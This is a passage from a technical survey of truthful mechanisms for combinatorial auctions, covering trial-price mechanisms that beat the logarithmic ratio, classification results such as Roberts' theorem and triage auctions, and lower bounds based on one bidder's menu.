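The same construction works with any power of two N in place of 8. For each r = 1, 2, 4, …, N, there are N/r items worth r to their owners, and a rival who values every more valuable item at exactly r. The optimum is N(log N + 1). At a price just under r, the rival gets N/r − 1 items at r each, and the owners of the items worth r add N, so the welfare is always below 2N. With N at about a million, there are about two million items, and the optimum is about 10.5 times the welfare at the best single price.

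This holds for every possible price, so the seller would gain nothing from knowing all the valuations or drawing the price at random. Charging different prices for different items does help. If each item costs slightly more than half of what it is worth to its owner, no rival buys anything, every owner buys, and the welfare is optimal. In a talk about the 2016 mechanism, which sets different prices for different items, Dobzinski names the single price as the main obstacle to beating log m.

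### Revenue can trail welfare

Another reason is the way researchers prove their ratios. Bidders never pay more than their bundles are worth to them, so the seller's revenue is a lower bound on welfare and is often easier to estimate. The proof for the 2006 mechanism for general valuations uses this bound.

Balcan and colleagues give an example in which the value of the items and the revenue from selling them differ by a logarithmic factor. A single submodular buyer values any k items at 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. If the buyer purchases k items, each costs at most 1/k, because removing any one of them lowers the bundle's value by only 1/k. The seller's revenue is therefore at most 1, whatever the item prices. With 10,000 items, the full set is worth about 9.8, so a proof that counts only revenue cannot show a ratio better than about 9.8.

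The mechanism's welfare can be much higher than its revenue. If every item is free, the buyer takes them all, and the welfare is optimal although the revenue is zero. The lemma for half the supporting prices avoids this problem by counting the bidders' profits as well as their payments.

When all items have the same price, revenue can fall short of the optimum by much more than a logarithmic factor. Balcan and colleagues construct an auction with two XOS buyers, in which the first buys just enough items to make the second switch to a far smaller bundle. The optimum exceeds the revenue from the best single price by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of log m. A random single price still achieves welfare within a logarithmic factor of the optimum, so revenue in this auction is a poor guide to how well the mechanism performs.

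### Extra copies are worth a logarithm

The remaining reason is that some proofs, including Krysta and Vöcking's, begin with several copies of each item, and reducing these to one copy can lower welfare. If 17 bidders each value each of 500 items at $1, the best welfare is $8,500 with 17 copies of every item and $500 with one. A proof that first finds a good allocation with about log m copies may therefore lose a factor of log m when it reduces that allocation to one copy.

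Extra copies help even more when bidders have general valuations. According to Vöcking, the ratio with m items and b copies of each is m^(1/(b+1)) · log(bm), up to a constant factor. With 10,000 items, the first factor is 100 for one copy and about 2 for 13 copies.

But a mechanism does not have to sell more copies of an item than exist. In the auction with 17 bidders, if each item has a fixed price of 50 cents, the first bidder to arrive buys all 500 items, and the welfare is the full $500.

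## The mechanisms that beat the logarithm

In 2016 Dobzinski presented a universally truthful mechanism with a ratio of √(log m) for XOS bidders. The mechanism runs a fixed-price auction that can charge different prices for different items, and it sets these prices by holding trial auctions and recording which items sell. Later mechanisms that improved on it also use trial sales to set their prices.

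### One round of trial auctions

In an auction of 65,536 items, log m is 16 and √(log m) is 4. If the seller knows that every supporting price lies between $1 and $65,536, sixteen doubling bins cover the range, so a random single price captures about a sixteenth of the optimum, ignoring constants. Dobzinski instead groups the bins into four chunks and gives each chunk a trial price equal to half the lowest price in the chunk.

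| Chunk | Bottoms of its four bins | Trial price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1, $2, $4, $8 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $16, $32, $64, $128 | $8 |
| 3 | $256, $512, $1,024, $2,048 | $128 |
| 4 | $4,096, $8,192, $16,384, $32,768 | $2,048 |

The mechanism then takes these steps:

1. Assign each bidder at random to a trial group or a final group, and pick a random position from one to four. Suppose it is the third.
2. Hold one fixed-price auction per chunk for the trial group, starting with the cheapest. All the items are on sale each time, every item costs the trial price, and the bidders arrive in the same random order.
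3. After each auction, stop with probability 1/4 and make its outcome final.
4. Otherwise, give every item that sold a new price, half the bottom of the third bin in that chunk. The possible prices are $2, $32, $512 and $8,192, and a later sale replaces an earlier price.
5. If no trial auction became final, sell all the items to the final group at these prices.

An item that sells at 50 cents and at $8, but not at the two higher trial prices, ends up priced at $32. If its supporting price is between $64 and $128, then $32 is between a quarter and a half of it. This is accurate enough for the lemma on fixed-price auctions.

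The full mechanism does not need to know the range of prices beforehand. Like the 2006 mechanism, it sets aside a random group of bidders who never win anything, here about a third of all bidders, and estimates the optimum by running the greedy algorithm on their answers. The estimate is rough, so the mechanism uses 4 log m bins instead of log m. With probability 1/2 it sells everything as a single lot instead, in case one bidder dominates.

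### What a sale shows about an item's price

At a trial price of $8, a bidder who values every item at just over $8 may buy them all, including items worth $100 to other bidders. Because of such bidders, no single-price auction can beat a log m approximation. Dobzinski's mechanism uses these purchases to identify items that may deserve a higher price. His central lemma is that when bidders arrive in random order, a fixed-price auction either has high welfare or sells most of the valuable items.

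Suppose a random 100 of 200 bidders take part. Count only the items in the chunk being tested, which all cost at most half of their supporting prices. Suppose the auction ends with $400 of unsold items, measured by supporting price, that belong to the 100 bidders who stayed out. If one of these absent bidders, drawn at random, arrived at the end, they would on average find $4 worth of their own items still on sale and could gain at least $2 by buying them. The participants were also drawn at random and had at least as many items to choose from at the same prices, so they gained at least $2 each on average, and the welfare is at least $200. Unsold items that belong to participants lead to a similar conclusion, since their owners could have bought them and must have gained at least as much from whatever they bought instead.

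An auction with low welfare must thus have sold the items that carry most of the value, though perhaps to the wrong bidders. In the proof, if a trial auction's average welfare is below 1/32 of its chunk's value, the items it sells must carry at least 3/4 of that value on average.

The mechanism cannot determine which of these has happened without losing truthfulness, so it randomizes to cover both cases. With four chunks, any given trial auction becomes the final outcome with probability at least 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 1 in 10. This is enough if chunks with good trial auctions hold at least a sixth of the total value.

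Otherwise, the remaining chunks hold at least 5/6 of the value, and items carrying 3/4 of that, or 5/8 of the total, sell in their trial auctions. Owners in the trial group hold half of the total value on average, and they can no longer buy. Even if all of their items sold, sold items carrying 1/8 of the total still belong to owners in the final group. The random position is right for each of these items with probability 1/4, and the mechanism reaches the final auction with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%.

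A sale can also push an item's price too high. An item with a supporting price of $4 may get the right price of $2 after the first trial auction and then sell to somebody at $128, which raises its price to $512. But the total supporting price of such items is small. If they sell at 32 times their supporting prices, that total is at most 1/32 of the optimum, because revenue never exceeds the optimum. Using the same position in every chunk keeps successive prices a whole chunk apart, a factor of 16 in the example and at least log² m in the full mechanism.

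The square root comes from balancing two losses that depend on the number of chunks, c. The mechanism loses a factor of about c when the welfare is in the trial auctions, because it has to stop at the right one, and a factor of about (log m)/c when the welfare is in the final auction, because it has to guess the right bin within a chunk. The two losses are equal when c is √(log m).

Bidders in the trial group answer questions in several auctions but can win items in only one, chosen by coin flips. Their answers set prices only for the final group, so honesty is an ex-post equilibrium. It need not be a dominant strategy, because the same bidders meet repeatedly. The first bidder could threaten to claim everything in the later auctions if the second asks for exactly two items now. Dobzinski prevents such threats by asking each bidder for their choices in all the auctions at once before moving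 on to the next bidder. Hiding the answers from the other bidders also prevents them.

The mechanism can run in polynomial time for bidders whose value for a bundle is the sum of its item values, up to a cap, although demand queries for such bidders are NP-hard in general. All its prices are integer multiples of a common unit, and the multiples are at most polynomial in m, so a bundle's total price can take only polynomially many values. A table with one row per item and one column per possible total is therefore enough to find the most profitable bundle.

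### Refining the prices round by round

Dobzinski left open whether √(log m) was the best possible ratio. In 2019 Assadi and Singla improved the ratio to (log log m)³ for XOS bidders. Their mechanism finds the position within the chunk by holding more trial auctions instead of guessing it.

Suppose there are 16 price levels, numbered 0 to 15. The first round holds four auctions, at levels 0, 4, 8 and 12. If an item sells at level 8 but not at 12, the second round tests it at levels 8, 9, 10 and 11. If it then sells at 9 but not at 10 or 11, its price settles at level 9. Each round divides the number of remaining levels by four, so 256 levels would take four rounds. With a constant number of auctions per round, about log log m rounds are enough for log m levels. Assadi and Singla describe the 2016 mechanism as the special case with a single round of √(log m) auctions.

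A bidder who took part in two rounds might hold back in the first to get lower prices in the second. Each round therefore has its own random trial group, and a last group buys at the final prices. With R rounds, each trial group contains 1/(10R) of the remaining bidders, so all the trial groups together contain at most a tenth of the bidders. Each of these small groups has to produce good prices for items whose owners are in later groups, since its own members will be gone when those prices apply.

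The Learnable-Or-Allocatable Lemma gives two possibilities for every round. Either the round refines the prices of most items, and on average the items it loses are worth at most 1/(3R) of the optimum, or a random auction from that round already has an average welfare of about 1/R² of the optimum. The proof covers three ways of losing an item:

- The item may fail to sell at its correct level. By the argument about the late arrival, either such items are worth little or the auction has high welfare.
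- It may sell at a level that is too high. The levels are a factor of at least 20R times the number of auctions per round apart, so the revenue from many such sales would exceed the optimum. To create these gaps, the mechanism uses only the odd-numbered or only the even-numbered levels, which costs half of the value on average.
- Its owner may be in the current trial group, which happens with probability 1/(10R).

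If every round refines the prices, the losses over R rounds add up to at most a third of the optimum. The odd or even levels hold half of the optimum on average, so items worth at least a sixth of the optimum have accurate prices in the last auction. That auction loses only a factor of log log m, because the levels are that factor apart.

The cube comes from rounds that do not refine the prices. First, a trial group contains about 1/(10R) of the remaining bidders, so value left unsold turns into welfare at a rate of about 1/(20R). Second, the unsold value may be as little as about 1/R of the optimum, because the mechanism must keep its loss in each of the R rounds to about that level. Third, the mechanism makes the outcome of any particular round final with probability about 1/R. The product of these three factors is about 1/R³, where R is about log log m. A more careful argument saves a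 factor of log log log m, which is about 2 for a million items.

### Subadditive bidders and a simpler search

For subadditive bidders, the best ratio was still the log m · log log m from 2007. One way to extend the new mechanisms would be to approximate each subadditive valuation with an XOS valuation, but some subadditive valuations differ from every XOS valuation by a factor of about log m. Dobzinski thought breaking the logarithmic barrier for these bidders looked challenging.

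Their prices are also more fragile. For XOS bidders, bad prices on some items do not spoil the guarantee for the others. The proof of the Learnable-Or-Allocatable Lemma relies on this, as it keeps track of a shrinking set of correctly priced items and ignores the rest. Good prices for subadditive bidders, which Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier found in 2020, come with a weaker guarantee. For any bundle U there are item prices and a random part S of U such that, for every set T of items that rivals may have taken,

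average of [v(S without T) − price of S] ≥ v(U)/a − price of T

where a is about log log m for subadditive bidders and a constant for XOS bidders. An XOS bidder can use half the supporting prices and let S be either all of U or nothing, with equal probability, which gives a = 4. The last term subtracts the full price of every lost item. Since v(U)/a may be a small part of the bundle's value, losing a few expensive items can use up the whole guarantee.

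Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, overcame this with a new proof and a simpler mechanism, which runs a binary search for the price of each item. For a million items, 64 candidate prices are enough. The mechanism randomly assigns each bidder to one of seven rounds and randomly picks the round whose outcome will be final. Each of the first six rounds is a fixed-price auction that prices each item at the middle of its remaining candidates. If the item sells, the mechanism discards the lower half of the candidates, and if not, the upper half. After six rounds, each item has one candidate price left, which the seventh auction uses.

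Suppose an item has eight candidate prices, $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $128, and its correct price is $32. The first auction offers it at $16. If it sells, the second offers it at $64, and if it doesn't sell at that price, the third offers it at $32. The search goes wrong if the item doesn't sell at $16 or does sell at $64, but the new proof counts a gain in both cases. If it doesn't sell at $16, its owner could have bought it for less than the correct price, had the owner been in that round. If it sells at $64, the seller collects more than the correct price.

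To turn this into a proof, we can imagine running the whole search without one bidder, Dana. Every item in her optimal bundle is then either available to her at or below its correct price in some round, or sold at or above its correct price in some round. This includes items that reach their correct price, since each is either unsold or sold when Dana's turn comes in the last auction.

Dana's round and the final round are independent draws from seven, so each combination has probability 1/49. If Dana is in the last of the seven rounds, she does not affect the earlier auctions, and the revenue from an item sold in one of them counts whenever that round is final. If her own round is final, she can buy any of her items available in it at a profit. Different items may be available in different rounds, but because her valuation is subadditive, her values for these separate sets add up to at least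 her value for all the items together. Dana's average profit plus the average revenue from her bundle is therefore at least 1/49 of the sum of her profit on the available items and the correct prices of the sold ones.

The sold items are the set T in the guarantee above. The revenue covers the price of T, up to a factor of 2 from rounding, leaving a share v(U)/a of the bundle's value. Summing over the bidders gives a ratio of 2a(R + 1)² for R search rounds, if the seller knows the highest value that any bidder places on the full set. Sampling half of the bidders to estimate this value worsens the ratio by another constant factor.

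The approximation ratio is (log log m)² for XOS bidders and (log log m)³ for subadditive bidders. The extra factor comes from the prices for subadditive bidders. The proof gives no guarantee for any single round, and Assadi and colleagues doubted that the 2019 round-by-round guarantee could hold for subadditive bidders. The mechanism needs only one query per bidder, either a value query or a demand query.

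### The limit of log log m

Assadi and Singla suspected in 2019 that their approach could not go below log log m, and Assadi and colleagues extended this suspicion in 2020 to every mechanism of this type. Neither paper proves such a limit, but the way the mechanisms work makes it plausible. A trial auction shows only whether an item sold at the price offered, so it takes about log log m auctions to single out one of log m candidate prices. The bidders who help set a price must not buy at it, so the mechanism has to divide the bidders among all these auctions. If only one auction can be final, most bidders are left out of it.

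The 2020 ratio for XOS bidders loses this factor twice, since the bidder's round and the final round must match. Assadi and colleagues asked whether one of these losses could be avoided. In October 2026, Rubinstein and Singla's *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* avoided one with a universally truthful mechanism for XOS bidders whose ratio is log log m, up to a constant factor.

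Their mechanism searches for prices at which each item sells about half the time, rather than for each item's correct price. Dütting and colleagues had used this idea in 2024 for bidders drawn from probability distributions.

| Price | Average revenue | Owner's average gain when it is unsold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2 | $3 | $5 |
| $8 | $4 | $1 | $5 |
| $14 | $7 | $0 | $7 |

The total is at least half the supporting price, whatever the price is. The seller can observe how often an item sells but not its supporting price, which depends on an optimal allocation that nobody has computed.

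Finding such prices for all items together is difficult, because changing one price affects the sales of other items. Rubinstein and Singla prove that a weaker condition is enough. If the item above costs $2, an extra sale adds $2 of revenue but takes away a possible gain of $8, so a low price does harm when the item sells too often. At $8, an extra sale adds $8 and takes away only $2, so a high price does harm when the item sells too rarely. The mechanism only has to avoid one pattern, in which items sell too often at prices below some cutoff and too rarely at prices above it. There are about log m possible cutoffs, and a standard learning procedure can guard against all of them after a number of rounds proportional to log log m.

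To run this without prior information, the mechanism uses half of the bidders to estimate the scale of the values and divides the rest into a number of blocks proportional to log log m. One block buys, and the others are used for training or stay out. The training blocks win nothing, so there is no second draw that has to match. The mechanism then picks one of the price lists used in training at random and offers it to the buying block. The bidders in that block account for about 1/log log m of the optimum on average, which explains the whole loss up to constant factors. As before, the mechanism sometimes sells all the items as a single lot, in case one bidder dominates.

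The remaining factor thus arises because the mechanism learns from bidders who could otherwise have bought something. The loss disappears when the seller can learn from enough samples instead. Rubinstein and Singla consider XOS bidders who arrive in a known order and whose valuations are drawn from unknown distributions. With about log log m samples from each distribution, their truthful mechanism has a ratio arbitrarily close to 2, which is the best possible in this setting even for a single item. With only one sample per bidder, the ratio is again log log m.

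For subadditive bidders, these ideas have not improved the (log log m)³ ratio from 2020. Chawla and Dang (2026), in *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations*, achieve a constant ratio of 120 with one sample per bidder. However, their algorithm is given each bidder's valuation on arrival and assigns a bundle without prices that would give bidders a reason to report truthfully, and a seller in the ordinary auction does not have the samples.

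### How large the auction must be

The table gives the ratios for two sizes of auction, leaving out constant factors.

| Ratio | Bidders and year | A million items | 2^1000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| log m | XOS, 2012 | 20 | 1,000 |
| √(log m) | XOS, 2016 | 4.5 | 32 |
| (log log m)³ | XOS, 2019; subadditive, 2020 | 80 | 990 |
| (log log m)² | XOS, 2020 | 19 | 99 |
| log log m | XOS, 2026 | 4.3 | 10 |

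The cube of log log m falls below log m only once log m reaches about 1,000, which corresponds to about 10^300 items. It falls below √(log m) only once log m reaches about 600 million. The guarantee for subadditive bidders improves at much smaller m, because the earlier ratio was log m · log log m, which exceeds (log log m)³ whenever there are more than 65,536 items.

Constants make the comparison even less favourable. With a million items, XOS bidders and a known highest value for the full set, the binary search has a proven ratio of 2 × 4 × 49, or 392, while a random single price has 168. The constant in Dobzinski's proof is above 1,000. None of these proofs is optimized for small constants, and the mechanisms may do better in practice than their guarantees. The new guarantees still matter for how the loss grows with the number of items, and they rule out log m as a lower bound for truthful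 mechanisms with XOS or subadditive bidders.

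## Impossibility proofs that classify all truthful mechanisms

The lower bound near √m for maximal-in-range mechanisms would hold for every deterministic truthful mechanism if no other kind had a good ratio. A natural way to prove this is to describe every truthful mechanism for a problem, with no limit on computation or communication, and then show that no efficient one does well. Dobzinski calls this plan "characterize and optimize" and reports that, before his work in 2010, every known impossibility result for efficient truthful mechanisms had followed it.

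### One private number

Truthful mechanisms are simple to describe when each bidder's private information is a single number, as when the seller knows which bundle each bidder wants but not how much they value it. Each bidder's menu is then one price, which depends on the other bidders' reports. A bidder wins if their value exceeds the price, so a winner who reports a higher value still wins. An allocation rule with this property is monotone. Conversely, any monotone rule has a threshold for each bidder, and charging each winner their threshold makes the rule truthful. The truthful mechanisms are therefore the monotone rules with threshold payments.

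One such rule is a greedy algorithm by Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham. It ranks bidders by their value divided by the square root of their bundle's size, then goes down the ranking, giving each bidder their bundle if all its items are still available. Suppose Ann wants one item and values it at $3, while Bob wants four items, including Ann's. Bob's score is half his value, so he ranks above Ann if he values his bundle at more than $6, and he pays $6 if he wins. The algorithm's approximation ratio is √m, and no efficient algorithm can do much better, even if bidders are honest, unless P = NP.

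In this setting the classification helps designers instead of producing a lower bound. *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions* (Mu'alem and Nisan, 2002) developed techniques for building efficient truthful mechanisms of this type. For many problems with one private number, the best truthful approximation ratios match those of ordinary algorithms.

### Roberts' theorem

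A bidder with a value for every bundle has many private numbers, but the menu still gives a kind of monotonicity. Suppose a bidder gets outcome a with values v and outcome b with values v′, while everyone else's reports stay the same. The reasoning about prices from the greedy auction with Red and Green then gives v′(b) − v′(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a). The bidder can move from a to b only if b has not lost value relative to a. However, this condition concerns one bidder at a time, and Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, consider it too unspecific to help prove lower bounds.

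Kevin Roberts proved a much more specific result in 1979 for unrestricted valuations. Imagine a town choosing one of several building projects, where each resident may have any value for each project. If at least three outcomes are possible, every truthful mechanism is an affine maximiser. With weights α and bonuses β, it always chooses, from a fixed set, the outcome a with the largest total

α₁v₁(a) + … + αₙvₙ(a) + β(a)

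Equal weights and no bonuses give VCG. The theorem fails for two outcomes, because a resident's private information is then one number, the amount by which they prefer one outcome to the other. For example, a majority vote between the two is truthful without payments, although it ignores how strongly residents feel.

Roberts' theorem completes the classification half of the plan for unrestricted valuations. The methods for bounding maximal-in-range mechanisms also apply to affine maximisers, so they can supply the lower-bound half.

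### Public projects

Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, carried out the whole plan for combinatorial public projects. In this problem, a mechanism must choose exactly k of m projects, and all players share the chosen set. Each player has a submodular valuation over sets of projects, and the aim is to maximise the total value. If players report their valuations honestly, a greedy algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of e/(e − 1), about 1.58.

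Roberts' theorem does not apply directly because submodular valuations are restricted. Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that its conclusion still holds: every truthful mechanism for this problem is an affine maximiser, whatever its approximation ratio. Their lower bound then follows by the same two-part argument as for maximal-in-range auctions.

Suppose there are 10,000 projects, the mechanism must choose 100, and one player values each project in some random set of 100 at $1 and the rest at nothing. A set of 100 projects fixed in advance contains one of the valuable projects on average, and the chance that it contains 10 or more is below 1 in 10 million. If the range has fewer than 10 million sets, some valuation makes every set in the range worth at most $9. The optimum is $100, so the ratio is above 11. With m projects, a ratio of m^(1/2−ε), for any constant ε > 0, requires a range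 of exponential size.

Optimising over such a range takes exponential communication, because two players can again privately mark some of the sets in it, which creates a disjointness problem. Therefore, no truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can achieve a ratio of m^(1/2−ε).

The proof needs another idea when valuations have short descriptions, because a short description cannot record an arbitrary choice of marks on an exponentially long list. Papadimitriou and colleagues used the Sauer–Shelah lemma. A family of sets shatters a group of items if every subset of the group is the intersection of the group with some set in the family. For example, the six pairs of items from a, b, c and d shatter the group {a, b}, since cd contains neither item, ac only a, bc only b, and ab both. By the lemma, any six different subsets of four items shatter some pair, and an exponentially large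 family over m items shatters a group whose size is a power of m. A mechanism that finds the best set in such a range can solve an NP-hard problem on the shattered items. *Limitations of Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Dughmi and Vondrák, 2011) states that this version of the bound holds unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe this as the first significant gap between mechanisms that are both truthful and efficient and those that are only one of the two. With 10,000 projects the two ratios are roughly 100 and 1.58, ignoring constants in the lower bound. But the classification depends on details of the problem. Letting the mechanism choose at most k projects instead of exactly k makes no difference for ordinary algorithms, since extra projects never reduce anyone's value. Dobzinski points out, however,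 that this change may allow truthful mechanisms that are not VCG-based, and the proof no longer applies.

*A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (2011) gives a truthful-in-expectation mechanism for this flexible version, with a ratio of about 1.58 for coverage valuations. These are submodular valuations in which each project covers a set of needs and a player values the needs covered. Even for this subclass, deterministic truthful mechanisms for the exact version cannot achieve a ratio better than about √m. The new mechanism is also randomised, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from being allowed to choose fewer projects.

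### Why auctions are harder to classify

In the public projects problem all players share one outcome, but a bidder in an auction cares only about their own bundle. An auction mechanism can therefore use one bidder's report to set the others' prices in almost any way. Suppose Alice can buy item a for $5, and Bob can buy item b for $5 if Alice's value for a is an even number of dollars and for $7 if it is odd. Alice has no reason to lie, since Bob's price doesn't affect her, and Bob cannot influence his own price. The auction is truthful, but no set of fixed weights and bonuses describes it.

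An auction like this has a very bad approximation ratio. Unlike Roberts' theorem, a useful classification of auctions therefore cannot cover every truthful mechanism. It has to use the approximation ratio or some other condition to exclude the strange ones.

*Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* (Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, 2003) added a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the choice between two allocations to depend only on how much each bidder prefers one to the other. The auction above violates it. If Bob values b at $6 and Alice's value for a rises from $8 to $9, Bob loses b. The outcome changes even though Alice gets a in both allocations and is indifferent between them before and after the rise.

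Under this condition, truthful combinatorial auctions must be affine maximisers or very nearly so. The condition holds automatically for unrestricted valuations, so the result gives a new proof of Roberts' theorem. It also holds for two bidders if the auction always sells every item, because each bidder's bundle then determines the other's. Selling everything seems harmless, since no bidder is worse off with an extra item. For several years, results like this supported the conjecture that VCG-based mechanisms were the only useful truthful ones.

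### Triage auctions

Dobzinski and Nisan found a counterexample in multi-unit auctions, where all m items are identical and a bidder's valuation gives a value for each quantity. Their triage auctions for two bidders are truthful but are not affine maximisers, and their approximation ratios can be arbitrarily close to 1.

The name refers to three ranges of valuations, based on how much of a bidder's value comes from the first item. The table shows the prices Bob faces when there are two items, the parameter θ is 0.8, and Alice values the pair at $100.

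| Alice's value for one item | VCG: one item | VCG: both | Triage: one item | Triage: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | $100 | $80 | $100 |
| $50 | $50 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| $90 | $10 | $100 | $22.50 | $112.50 |

When one item is worth between 20% and 80% of the pair, the prices are the same as under VCG. Below 20%, the single-item price stays at $80. Above 80%, both of Bob's prices rise by the same amount. Bob's valuation determines Alice's prices in the same way.

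Suppose Alice values one item at $10 and the pair at $100, while Bob values one item at $85 and a second at nothing. VCG gives Alice both items, for a welfare of $100. In the triage auction, Bob buys one item for $80. Alice would have to pay $21.25 for one item or $106.25 for both, so she buys nothing. The second item goes unsold and the welfare is $85. Because triage auctions can leave items unsold, the result for auctions that always sell everything does not cover them.

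The ratio in this example is 1.18, and with θ = 0.8 it cannot exceed 1/θ, or 1.25. Setting θ to 0.99 gives a ratio of 1.01, and setting it to 1 gives VCG.

Triage auctions are not efficient when the number of items, m, is large. An efficient mechanism for a multi-unit auction must run in time polynomial in log m, the number of digits needed to write a quantity. In a triage auction, Bob's price for almost every quantity k is his price for all m items minus Alice's value for the remaining m − k. Finding his most profitable quantity therefore means finding the best allocation, as under VCG, and that problem is too hard to solve in the time allowed.

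### A classification that uses the ratio

Triage auctions are the only exceptions in the smallest case if we also assume that the auction is scalable, meaning that its allocation stays the same when all the values are multiplied by the same number, for instance by stating them in cents instead of dollars. Dobzinski and Nisan proved that every scalable truthful auction of two identical items between two bidders is a triage auction if its ratio is below 2.

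The proof repeatedly uses the approximation ratio to constrain prices. In one step, the bidders value only the pair. By scalability, Bob's price for the pair is a fixed multiple p of Alice's value, and Alice's price is a fixed multiple q of Bob's. If p and q are both 1/2 and each bidder values the pair at $100, both will buy it for $50, which is impossible. If p and q are both 2, neither will buy it, and the welfare is zero. The same reasoning excludes every case except pq = 1, so the two prices are equivalent to giving one bidder's values a fixed weight. Other steps determine the single-item prices in the three ranges.

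The result extends to larger auctions because each contains many two-item auctions. Suppose there are 100 items, Alice's value increases only when she reaches 30 items and 80 items, and Bob's only at 40 and 90. Then 30 items count as one item for Alice and 80 count as two, and the same holds for Bob with 40 and 90. The mechanism must behave as a triage auction on such valuations. The same quantity can count as one item in one of these two-item auctions and as two items in another, and its price must work in both. This forces θ to be 1 in most of these two-item auctions, which leaves weighted VCG prices.

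If the mechanism is scalable and has a ratio below 2, it must then find the exact weighted optimum whenever a single item is worthless to both bidders and having m − 1 items is worth no more than having m − 2. This takes communication exponential in log m. Every efficient scalable truthful auction with two or more bidders therefore has a ratio of at least 2. The bound holds for all types of query, and it is the best possible because an efficient truthful mechanism achieves a ratio of 2. Efficient algorithms that need not be truthful can get arbitrarily close to 1, so there is a gap between truthful and non-truthful algorithms for scalable auctions.

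Dobzinski and Nisan believed that the scalability assumption was unnecessary but could not remove it. Only the classification for two items and two bidders uses it, so removing it there would extend the lower bound to all truthful multi-unit auctions.

This approach has not led to a similar result for combinatorial auctions with submodular bidders. Two bidders are not enough, because selling all the items as a single lot already achieves a ratio of 2. A bound near √m probably requires a classification for many bidders, and Dobzinski wrote that researchers did not even have a good conjecture about which mechanisms such a classification would contain. For mechanisms that are truthful in expectation, he knew of no classification even under Roberts' unrestricted valuations. In 2024 Ron and colleagues judged that earlier work had taken the approach roughly to its limit and that a full classification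 might be out of reach.

### Shattering without a classification

Researchers have had more success extending the other half of the plan. The Sauer–Shelah lemma suits public projects, where each project is either chosen or not, but in an auction each item has many possible recipients. Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2009), in *VC v. VCG*, began adapting the lemma to divisions of items among bidders, and Daniely, Schapira and Shahaf (2014), in *Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension*, found a general version.

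The VC dimension of a family of sets is the size of the largest group of items it shatters. Daniely and colleagues define a k-dimension for collections of allocations. A collection k-shatters a group of items if each item in the group has its own list of k possible recipients and every combination of choices from these lists occurs in some allocation. If the largest such group has d items, a collection of ways to divide m items among n bidders has at most

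m^d × n^(kd) × (k − 1)^m

members. For example, there are 3^m ways to divide the items among three bidders, and any collection much larger than 2^m must include every possible division of some sizeable group of items among all three.

For single-minded bidders, they use this to show that a maximal-in-range mechanism with a ratio of m^(1−ε) must include in its range every division of some large group of items among a large group of bidders. Finding the best of these divisions is NP-hard. The greedy mechanism for bidders with known bundles, which has a ratio of √m, therefore does far better than any efficient maximal-in-range mechanism.

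Daniely and colleagues also obtained a bound for all deterministic truthful mechanisms with general valuations, using an argument about one bidder's menu, introduced by Dobzinski, instead of a classification. Their bidders have k-local valuations, in which some k items account for almost all of any bundle's value. An algorithm that need not be truthful can repeatedly pick the bidder with the highest value for the remaining items and give that bidder the k items that matter most. This takes items from the optimal bundles of at most k other bidders, each worth no more than what the chosen bidder has just received, so the ratio is at most 2k. With k equal to m^ε, no efficient truthful mechanism has a ratio of m^(1−ε). For 10,000 items and k = 10, the two ratios are 20 and, ignoring constants, 1,000.

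To prove this, Daniely and colleagues show that a truthful mechanism with a better ratio must sometimes offer a bidder an exponentially large menu of bundles of equal size at nearly equal prices. By the ordinary Sauer–Shelah lemma, these bundles shatter a large group of items. The proof treats these items as the vertices of a graph and gives the bidder a high value for any bundle whose vertices touch every edge. Prices make larger covers unattractive, so the bidder's most profitable bundle reveals whether a small cover exists. The mechanism must award that bundle by the taxation principle, so it must answer an NP-hard question.

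The bound holds if NP ⊄ P/poly, meaning that small circuits cannot solve every problem in NP, even with a different circuit for each input size. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The proof needs the stronger assumption because the shattered group exists but may be hard to find, and a circuit can have it built in.

The result concerns running time and does not carry over to communication. Each valuation in the proof has a short description, so bidders could send their whole valuations, and a mechanism with unlimited computation could then run VCG exactly. Daniely and colleagues list as an open question how powerful truthful mechanisms are for general valuations when they use demand queries or unrestricted messages.

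## Impossibility proofs based on one bidder's hard choice

In 2010 Dobzinski showed how to prove a lower bound for truthful mechanisms by studying one bidder, without describing every truthful mechanism. By the taxation principle, a truthful mechanism must give each bidder the most profitable entry on their menu. The proof shows that a mechanism with a good approximation ratio must sometimes offer a bidder an enormous menu, then gives that bidder a valuation that makes the best entry very hard to find. This argument, called the direct method, was the model for the work of Daniely and colleagues on general valuations.

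Dobzinski's theorem concerns n submodular bidders who answer value queries. A deterministic truthful mechanism with a ratio of n/10 must make at least

e^(m/n²) / (10n²m⁶)

queries. With a million items and 50 bidders, the formula gives about 10^133 queries for a ratio of 5. With 100 bidders it gives only about 270 queries for a ratio of 10, so the bound is useful only if n stays somewhat below √m. Setting n to m^(1/2−ε), for any constant ε > 0, makes the exponent m^(2ε). No deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomially many value queries can therefore achieve a ratio of m^(1/2−ε).

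The theorem's n/10 bound can be improved by at most a factor of ten, because selling everything as a single lot has a ratio of n. The greedy algorithm, which assumes honest bids, has a ratio of 2 and needs about 50 million queries in the auction with 50 bidders.

### Forcing a large menu

In the first step, each of the n bidders wants each of the m items with probability 1/n. A bidder values a wanted item at $1 and any other item at $1/m³, and values a set of items at the sum of their values. With a million items and 50 bidders, about 64% of the items are wanted by at least one bidder, so the optimum is about $636,000. A mechanism with a ratio of 5 must achieve at least $127,000, or an average of about 2,500 wanted items per bidder.

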